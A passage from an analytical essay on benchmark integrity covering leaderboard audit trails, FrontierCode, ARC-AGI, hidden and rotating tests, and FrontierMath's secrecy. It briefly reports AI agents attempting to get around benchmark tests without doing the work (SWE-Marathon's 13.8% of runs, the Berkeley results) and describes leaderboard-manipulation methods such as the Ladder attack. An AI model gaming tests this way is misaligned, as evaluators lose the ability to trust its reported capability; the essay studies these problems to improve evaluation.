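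Ganhotra, whose article *Communications of the ACM* has accepted for publication, proposes a rule that would make such decisions easier to check: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated requirements its tests assume
- what the evaluators did to detect or prevent leaks
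- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

OpenAI's audits do not meet this standard because the company published its findings without listing the tasks it considered broken. With that list, other researchers could recalculate every model's score on the remaining tasks and see whether the ranking changed.

Ganhotra wants the rule to apply to companies' internal benchmarks as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement gives a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for the previous model, but does not explain what the benchmark contains. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, advertised its Composer 2.5 model with results on its own CursorBench. Outsiders cannot check these numbers. Keeping a benchmark secret stops other developers from training on it, but its owner can still tune a model to it.

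An audit trail would be expensive for small groups. The first OpenAI audit needed more than 800 individual reviews, and the second needed more than 1,400. An audit trail would also do little to address training on the test task, since models trained on SWE-Gym or SWE-smith could pass a check for leaks. Developers would also have to disclose such training for readers to judge how much of a gain was likely to carry over to other work.

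### What developers report in late 2026

Developers now advertise coding ability with newer benchmarks. The headline charts in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement include Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of the more expensive GPT-6.2 Astra on the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

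Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark aimed at the gap that METR had measured. The score combines several criteria for whether a maintainer would want to merge the patch, including its design and thoroughness, and a patch that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Experienced open-source maintainers had written the criteria for the first version. Compared with version 1.1, the human solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files on average. All six models that Cognition compared on both versions did worse on the new one:

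| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Five of the models kept the same order, while SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Training for the older version could cause such a fall, but SWE-2 may instead be weaker on the new tasks because they are larger and more varied.

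If developers now compete on FrontierCode, they have a reason to improve the code quality that Verified ignored. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* already has a section on "cleaner code style". Customers who have to maintain the code also want it to be cleaner, so the benchmark may not be the cause. Cognition has commercial interests too, because it sells Devin, a coding agent that runs on models from companies Cognition ranks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement includes praise for the model's performance in Devin, based on another internal benchmark.

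Designers of new benchmarks also have to stop models from passing without doing the work. In April 2026, Berkeley researchers showed that eight major AI benchmarks could give near-perfect scores to systems that had not solved the tasks (ai.rud.is, *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks*, 2026). *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks, had people try to defeat its tests before release and added several layers of checks. It recorded attempts to get around the intended work in 13.8% of runs. The best agents at the time solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

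Companies also advertise finished work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with projects the models helped complete before release, including software migrations that Anthropic's engineers could not have done without them. A working migration is better evidence of useful programming than a few extra points on a benchmark. But Anthropic chose the examples, and a buyer cannot tell from them whether a rival's model would have done the same job.

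## ARC-AGI, a benchmark meant to redirect research

The people who run ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, want it to change what AI researchers work on. Their contest, the ARC Prize, rewards systems that solve unfamiliar puzzles on limited hardware, provided the winners publish their methods. It has attracted thousands of teams, some of which built systems very unlike the leading commercial models. There is less evidence that the contest changed the direction of AI research as a whole. The best-known jump in scores came from a commercial reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before answering, and companies would probably have built such models anyway.

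### A test of learning instead of skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the computer scientist François Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If one program needs ten practice games to play a new board game well and another needs ten million, they end up equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. Chollet defined intelligence as this efficiency in learning skills. A benchmark that measures only skill gives developers a reason to increase it by other means, for instance by collecting training data that resembles the test.

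Chollet tried to remove that option in his own benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, by giving every puzzle a different rule. In the format that *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes, the solver sees typically three pairs of coloured grids, each showing a pattern before and after the rule changes it. The solver then has two attempts to produce the "after" grid for a new "before" grid.

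In a simple puzzle, the first grid of each pair might contain green lines on a black background, some forming closed loops and others with gaps. The second grid is the same, except that the inside of every closed loop is yellow. The new grid has loops of other shapes and sizes. People quickly see that they should colour only the insides of closed loops, but a program that only recorded which positions turned yellow would fail. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic concepts such as objects, counting, and inside and outside, which children typically acquire before the age of four.

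Critics have questioned both Chollet's definition of intelligence and his test. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes the definition but doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. If so, a prize could lead researchers to spend years improving performance on coloured-grid puzzles.

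ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes ARC-AGI as a research tool for focusing attention on unsolved problems. It says that passing the benchmark would not amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

### Rules that steer effort

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which launched its first contest in 2024. The ARC Prize page for 2026 lists three goals: to get more researchers exploring new ideas, to advance open-source work and to speed up the discovery of AGI. In MacKenzie's terms, the organisers want the benchmark to be effectively performative. Several rules serve this purpose:

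- A private test decides the prizes, so teams cannot win by memorising published answers.
- Entries run offline on limited hardware, so a team can neither call a commercial model over the internet nor win by spending more on computing. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that had four graphics processors and 12 hours.
- Teams must publish their code before they receive their official score on the private test. The 2025 winners, from the chip company NVIDIA, built on a winning entry from 2024.
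- A separate prize rewards papers. In 2025 the best paper earned $50,000, twice as much as the top score. Third place went to a system that solved only 4% of the puzzles in that year's benchmark.

The organisers also pay for good entries halfway through the contest, which gives other teams time to learn from them. ARC Prize says these milestone prizes should inspire people to try new ideas.

These rules apply only to the contestants. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic appear on a separate leaderboard, where they can spend far more and need not publish their methods. The organisers can influence these companies mainly through publicity, which has had some success. In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results in their model cards. Some AI companies also donate to the ARC Prize Foundation, which says the money does not influence its testing.

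The contest has grown considerably. The figures up to 2025 come from the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and those for 2026 from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Year | Benchmark | Teams | Papers | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | no paper prize | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 47 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 90 | 24.0% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | 8,466 | 708 | 91.3% and 72.6% |

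The 2026 total combines two competitions, so it may count some teams twice. The prize fund had also roughly doubled since 2024, and AI coding agents had probably made it easier to build an entry. The growth shows that more people worked on the puzzles, but it doesn't show what they would have done otherwise.

### OpenAI's o3 and the public puzzles

Language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%. With about 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%.

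The larger run cost an estimated $4,560 per puzzle at retail prices, compared with $26 for the smaller one and about $5 for a person. That run and a similar one on the public puzzles would together have cost about $1.2 million. Chollet had warned that developers could increase a system's skill by training it on more data, and here OpenAI gained about 12 points by using more computing power. ARC Prize responded by requiring developers to report costs alongside scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

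OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. The scored puzzles were different, so this was training on the test task rather than contamination. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist quoted in Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, objected that a solver should not need much specific training for such puzzles. But the organisers publish the training puzzles so that systems can learn the format and basic concepts. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much the training had helped.

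The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 did worse. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on the puzzles. But OpenAI had also tuned it for chat and ran it with less computing power, so the drop does not isolate the effect of training on the puzzles. As with Llama 4, the public got a different model from the one that had earned the famous score.

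By then the organisers had doubts about ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), four competitions had used the same 100 private puzzles and reported about 10,000 scores on them, which created a risk of overfitting to the test set. Together, the 2020 contestants had also solved 49% of the puzzles by brute force, with programs that tried huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. Nearly half of the benchmark therefore did not require the kind of learning that Chollet wanted to encourage.

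### How models became familiar with the format

The organisers released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but used more complicated rules, which took people about five minutes to work out instead of 30 seconds. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle. The released version of o3 scored under 3%.

Commercial models caught up within about 15 months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% in late 2025, and Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In December 2026, four teams in the open competition passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names Yi-Chia Chen as the first winner.

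The organisers think some of the commercial progress came from familiarity with the format. They gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or any colours, but in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

A developer could go further and have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. A model that has practised on enough similar rules may have little left to learn during the test, which would defeat the purpose of giving each private puzzle a new rule.

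The colours are good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material but show little about how much it helped. The colour code is public, so a model could have learned it from web pages about the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how the exposure affected scores or tell whether it was intentional. They also regard the improvement in reasoning models as partly real, because the models can now adapt to puzzles somewhat unlike those they have seen.

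### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over memory

The organisers changed the format in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, and the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Only 25 games are public, while 110 are private and deliberately different from the public ones. Each game has several levels. If a typical successful human player needs h moves to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is:

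(h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many moves as the human player gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the human. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third.

At launch, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The organisers contrasted this with people, who could "solve 100% of the environments". The 100% figure means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% by the benchmark's formula.

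The organisers tested every model with the same minimal scaffold so that the official ranking would leave out gains from systems built specifically for ARC-AGI-3. To support this policy, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a scaffold that researchers had developed using three public games. Opus 4.6 was then tested with it on two other games. Its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one and stayed at 0% on the other. The scaffold therefore did carry over to one unfamiliar game, although the organisers took these results as proof that such scaffolds do not.

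OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects that the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, as it does in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out such provider-specific settings to make the comparison fair.

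Testing models with a common scaffold, the software built around a model, keeps a company from improving its rank through its own software, but customers use the model with that software. ARC Prize now reports some models' scores under two setups, a standard one that lets a model keep notes and another that uses the company's own memory features. In the results of 4 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with OpenAI's features. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard setup and 97.5% with Google's features. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

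A rise from 0.5% to 81.2% in under nine months could reflect better general learning, practice on similar games or both. The organisers try to exclude systems designed for the benchmark, but they test commercial models through the companies' servers and cannot inspect the training data.

The formula also leaves out how much a model computes between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% for about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game. The model used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, but this is efficient learning only if efficiency is measured without counting computing power.

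The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether models can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### Whether the prize produced new methods

The organisers credit the contest with advancing several methods. One is test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters on the few examples in a puzzle before answering. This method produced the winning scores in 2024 and 2025. Another is the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro and raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, though the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

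The organisers also present the benchmark as an early signal of reasoning models, which later made coding agents commercially successful. ARC-AGI-1 scores did reflect the change dramatically. That makes the benchmark a predictive measure, but does not show that it helped cause the change. ARC Prize's own article on o3 called this line of work "a long time coming" and noted that the head of DeepMind had hinted at research on a similar idea in June 2023, a year before the prize began.

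The organisers expect the best ideas from independent researchers to reach commercial models. Their example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning, which they trace to OpenAI's o1. Researchers introduced the technique in 2022, before the prize began, so it shows that research ideas can reach commercial models but not that the prize produced them.

The prize more plausibly encouraged work on very small systems. Its best paper of 2025 described a network with 7 million parameters that solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1, and another winning paper described one with 76,000 parameters that solved 20%. Companies selling general-purpose models had little reason to build either. The prize gave these researchers money and attention, although the larger network extended an earlier design.

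In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the independent researcher Vakde says he trained his own small model on the puzzles because they gave him a cheap way to test ideas about learning from few examples. He already thought this was the most important problem in AI. The benchmark may have done more to help people like him with work they already wanted to do than to change their direction.

The 2026 results also suggest that contestants took ideas from companies. Frieder started with a freely available Qwen model of 176 billion parameters, compressed it to fit the permitted hardware and ran it with software from OpenAI's coding agent. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, with "no silver bullet". The hardware limit rewarded compression, which is useful elsewhere but is mostly engineering rather than a new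 theory of learning. In January 2026 the organisers had already written that engineering was the main obstacle to high accuracy on the grid puzzles, while efficiency still needed new ideas.

### Whether gains on the puzzles carry over

The organisers argue that ARC-AGI-3 tests abilities that matter well beyond games. When they announced the 2026 results, they pointed to recent AI proofs in mathematics, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, and said such work draws on the same abilities to set goals, plan, remember and explore. But models have improved at many things at once, so better puzzle scores and better mathematics may both come from more general progress.

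A model can also solve a hard research problem and still do badly on ARC-AGI. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, although its official ARC-AGI-3 score was only 7.8%. Chollet and colleagues, who organise the benchmark, reasonably answer that current models reason well where they have broad knowledge and a reliable way to check answers, as in mathematics. A benchmark of unfamiliar games can then reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in mathematics. The low score was also partly due to the scaffold.

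Mitchell proposed checking more directly by giving models variations of the same puzzles, or problems outside ARC-AGI that use the same concepts. *PotARCin* (2026) takes the first approach and tests whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related ones.

At least one ARC-AGI method has worked on a different problem. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a system without neural networks that searches for short programs to explain the puzzles' coloured grids. It solved 13.3% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each. They then adapted the approach to noisy measurements from physics, biology and business, and it rediscovered known equations for how the quantities change over time. The underlying method is therefore useful beyond the puzzles, but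 they had to build a separate version for the equations, and scoring a few more points on the puzzles would not necessarily have improved that version.

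## Hidden and random tests as a remedy

Hiding a test, as ARC Prize does, stops contestants from memorising the answers. It may also make developers work on more skills, because they do not know which ones the evaluator will test. A mathematical analysis from 2026 supports this idea but finds that the benefit can wear off as the evaluator keeps using the test. However, outsiders cannot check a hidden test for errors or find out who has seen it.

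### A game between evaluator and developer

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, treat benchmarking as a game. A task f gives each model θ a score f(θ). Each task also has a weight μ(f), which is its share of everything people need from AI models. The evaluator wants a model with a high weighted average over all tasks, but it knows only some of them. The developer may know tasks that the evaluator does not, because AI companies build private tests of their own. The game has three steps:

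1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer reads the announcement and builds the model that it expects to score highest.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing from skills outside the list. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can guarantee the best model in this case. For any list, some other model could beat the top scorer at an unlisted task important enough to outweigh everything on the list. This is a worst case, and a model built for the list may also do well on other tasks, as many early ImageNet models did, but the evaluator cannot tell from scores on the list alone.

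Suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a hidden collection and uses only the score on that task. The developer's best plan is to weight each task by π̃(f), the probability it assigns to that task being drawn. The developer will therefore work even on a task the evaluator has never heard of, if it thinks the task might be in the collection.

In the earlier example of ten units of effort and two skills, suppose the evaluator can test only one skill. If the evaluator says so, the developer puts all ten units into that skill and the model's value is 3.16. If the developer thinks both skills are equally likely to be tested, it splits its effort evenly and the value is 4.47, the highest possible. This happens only because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test.

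The main theorem limits how much worse the developer's model θ_M can be than the best possible model. With u(θ) for a model's weighted average over all tasks, it states:

max u(θ) − u(θ_M) ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π̃)

B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's expectations differ from what people need. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π̃ over all tasks, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If the developer expects exactly the mix of tasks that people need, the distance is zero and the developer builds the best model.

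The guarantee is weak unless the developer's expectations are nearly right. The loss can never be larger than B, so the bound adds nothing once the distance reaches a quarter. With two equally important skills, this happens if the developer thinks one has a 75% chance of coming up. However, the factor of 4 can be reduced to 2. The developer's model is at least as good as any other under the developer's own weights, so only the difference between the two sets of weights can cause a loss, and that loss is at most 2B · TV.

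### Precise scores reveal more of the test

The score on a single task depends mostly on luck, so in practice an evaluator would draw several. If task scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average score on k tasks has a standard error of about 0.3/√k. But drawing more tasks also shows the developer more of what the evaluator tends to ask. Even if the evaluator never publishes the tasks, testing a commercial model through the developer's servers may reveal them.

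For repeated tests, Truong and colleagues assume that the developer knows every task, starts with correct expectations and then adjusts them to the tasks it sees. With 1,000 tasks in all, the loss after t rounds is at most:

4B · kt/(kt + 1,000)

The fraction shows how far the developer's expectations have moved from what people need towards what the evaluator has asked so far. Once it reaches a quarter, after about 333 observed tasks, the bound guarantees nothing:

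| Tasks per round | Standard error of the score | Rounds until the bound guarantees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 67 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 17 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 7 |

On a weekly leaderboard, the guarantee would last seven weeks with 50 tasks a round and more than a year with five. But with five tasks, scores would typically be off by 13 percentage points, making it hard to tell the leading models apart. With the tighter factor of 2, the guarantee would last three times as long in each case. The ranking won't necessarily fail when the guarantee runs out, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the loss.

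### Adding the missing tasks

The evaluator can slow and eventually reverse this loss by finding what its test omits. In the model, the evaluator finds a neglected area each round, perhaps from users' complaints, and moves a share ρ of the test's weight there. If ρ is 10%, half of the original bias disappears in about seven rounds, although some error remains because each correction is rough.

Corrections also make the developer's knowledge go out of date, so in the long run the developer has the equivalent of only k/ρ useful observations. With five tasks a round and ρ at 10%, that is 50 observations, and the leakage formula limits the loss to 0.19B however long the leaderboard runs. With 50 tasks a round, it is 500 observations, too many for the formula to guarantee anything.

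Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round, which adds the variance of the score to the loss from leakage. For 1,000 tasks, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a 10% correction rate, the result is about three tasks per round. The score would then have a standard error of 0.17, so the formula gives much less weight to precision than most leaderboard users would.

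They tested these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU. They used 48 models' answers to 13,542 questions to identify eight underlying skills. The simulated evaluator could test only four of these skills, so of the 400 questions in the pool, it knew only the 90 that required none of the other four. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

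When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer's model stayed well below the best possible model, no matter how many tasks there were. With a hidden random task, the developer's model came close to the best, but only if the developer knew about nearly all the skills and had enough tasks to practise on. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks. With a correction rate of 10% or 20%, the loss rose at first and then fell.

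The simulation used real data for the skills, but the researchers assumed how the developer would behave. It therefore shows that the mathematics works on a realistic set of questions, not that companies would respond this way. For example, a company might correctly guess that a small university team can test very little. Adding tasks is also slow. HELM, a collection of benchmarks run by Stanford University, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year.

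### Limiting what repeated submissions reveal

*The Ladder*, by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, describes how a contestant with no skill at the task can learn a hidden test's answers from the scores alone. Suppose a competition scores entries on 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. Each list kept is barely better than chance, but the combined list would score about 61%, even though it would be right only half the time on new labels.

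Blum and Hardt propose publishing a new score only if it clearly beats the contestant's previous best. Otherwise the site shows the old score again. On average, 1,000 random lists would set a new record only seven or eight times, and even fewer would be clear improvements, so the attacker would learn very little.

The method also seems to put honest contestants at little disadvantage. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, only a few places in the top ten changed. The differences from Kaggle's own ranking were not statistically significant.

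If the site keeps a separate record for each contestant, the method fails when someone opens several accounts. The method also protects only one set of answers, so a developer who knows what kind of questions the test contains can still train on similar ones.

### Renewing the questions

Other evaluators replace questions before they become too familiar. *LiveBench* (2024) describes a benchmark that takes questions from recent sources such as mathematics competitions and research papers. Every question has an objectively correct answer, so scoring needs no AI judge. According to *Position*, the benchmark replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, which renews the whole test roughly every six months.

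Replacing questions regularly means that memorised answers soon lose their value, but training on the test task still raises scores, because next month's questions will resemble this month's. In Truong and colleagues' terms, replacing questions does not correct the test unless the new ones cover neglected skills. LiveBench has partly done this by adding a seventh category to its original six. Replacing questions also makes scores harder to compare over time, because models tested in different months may have answered different questions.

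*Dynabench* (2021) describes a more demanding approach, in which people look for questions that the current model gets wrong. Developers train the next model on those questions, and the process repeats. The benchmark is meant to be a "moving post" that models never permanently reach.

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) proves that this process can stall after three rounds. The proof assumes that developers can always build a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current data, and that people then find examples of all its mistakes. If three successive models vote on each answer, their combined error falls to the order of ε², so an error of 10% might fall to around 1%. The vote works because each model has trained on its predecessors' mistakes, so two of them seldom fail on the same question.

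Further rounds may not help, because each batch of old mistakes becomes a smaller part of the data. After 20 rounds, one batch makes up about 5%, so a model allowed a 10% error rate can get the whole batch wrong and lose what earlier models had learned. Wrong labels make this worse, because a good model appears to fail on mislabelled questions, and people keep adding more of those questions to the data.

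Shirali and colleagues found that running several of these processes and combining the results can reduce the error to the order of ε³, but this is much harder to organise. Their stalling result is a worst case, and real gains may last longer, although their simulations showed similar stalls. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports an experiment in which performance began to level off after 20 rounds.

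Choosing questions because particular models fail them can also make a ranking unfair. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Those five models therefore started at a disadvantage to any new model, even one that was no better.

### Changing how the scores are combined

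An evaluator can also make a ranking harder to manipulate without changing any questions. Gordienko and colleagues treated each task in a benchmark as a voter and training on that task as a bribe. They then calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. They used 22 models tested on MMLU's 57 subjects, and 4,507 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard tested on 24 BBH tasks. The median results were:

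| How the ranking combines tasks | MMLU subjects needed | BBH tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A model's win rate on a task is the share of models it equals or beats. When models are ranked by average score, a jump from 30% to 100% on one subject can make up for small deficits on many others. The same jump raises a model's average win rate only according to how many rivals it overtakes on that subject, so the developer has to improve on far more subjects.

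The smallest set of tasks to train on can be very hard to compute under the win rate. This difficulty gives little protection in practice, because standard software found the exact answer for both benchmarks.

The calculation assumes that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100% without lowering its other scores, so real developers would usually need to train on more tasks. But the table describes a typical model, and a model already near the top may need very few. When models are ranked by average score, 14% of them could have topped the MMLU ranking by training on at most five subjects, compared with 5% when they are ranked by win rate.

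When models are ranked by win rate, adding or removing a weak model can change the order of the top models, as Hardt's voting example illustrated. HELM used the win rate at first but switched to average scores for its 2025 ranking, partly for this reason.

### Scores from what users do

Some evaluators record what people do with a tool's output instead of setting questions. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer et al., 2026) ranks AI tools that comment on programmers' code. An AI judge checks what the programmer did after each suggestion and counts the suggestion as useful if the programmer acted on it. The benchmark covers more than 500,000 pull requests reviewed by 18 tools, and it adds new ones every day. It has no fixed list of questions that could leak, and a company would have to influence thousands of independent programmers to change its score much.

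Programmers' actions are only a rough guide to quality, because a programmer may ignore a good suggestion when busy or accept a trivial one because it is easy. To check for this, experts assessed 150 of the comments without knowing how the programmers had responded. Across 11 tools, the experts' ratings and the share of suggestions that programmers acted on had a rank correlation of 0.69. The ranking also depends heavily on the weight given to finding more problems relative to avoiding useless comments. Ten of the 15 tools in the main comparison reached the top five under at least one of five scoring methods.

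Zhang and colleagues list several ways to manipulate the result. A company could deploy its tool mainly in projects where programmers accept most suggestions, create projects that make rival tools look bad, or tailor comments to the AI judge. The benchmark limits how much any one project can count, but its designers do not claim to have prevented every kind of manipulation. Most of them work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

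### FrontierMath and the cost of secrecy

Conflicts of interest matter more when the test is hidden. OpenAI advertised o3 using FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI, which kept the problems from the public and from OpenAI's rivals, but not from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers.

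Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but did not receive it until shortly before OpenAI announced o3 that December. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians had written problems, and many did not know about the arrangement. In a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI wrote that it should have made openness with the mathematicians "a non-negotiable part of our agreement".

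There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its verbal promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems. But a developer with access to a test can benefit without training on it, for instance by collecting similar problems or using the scores to choose between versions of a model. Other companies had to prepare without this access, so they had a reason to work broadly that OpenAI did not.

The 50 problems with withheld solutions offer a partial check. If OpenAI's models did much better on the other 250, that would suggest an unfair advantage. But for a model that solves about half the problems, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so even a gap of 15 points could be due to chance. OpenAI could also have found the missing solutions itself, since it had the problems.

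Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Epoch AI reported in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, and it assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. But in May 2026, its notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the corrected version, released in June and described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public.

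Epoch AI found and published these errors itself. Public benchmarks contain many errors too, as the SWE-bench audits showed, but outsiders can recheck them without waiting for the owner. Wohnig and colleagues therefore propose keeping questions secret only while they are in use. The evaluator would first publish a hash of each test, a short code calculated from its contents that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. It would release the questions after retiring them, and anyone could check that they matched the hash. This would expose later changes and let others look for errors, but it would not reveal whether a developer had seen the questions in advance.

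Open mathematical problems avoid some of this conflict because they have no answer key to hide. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify, so nobody has to trust a secret solution. But the list is fixed and public, so developers have no direct reason to improve at mathematics that the 68 problems do not require, and a published proof of any of them could end up in the next model's training data.
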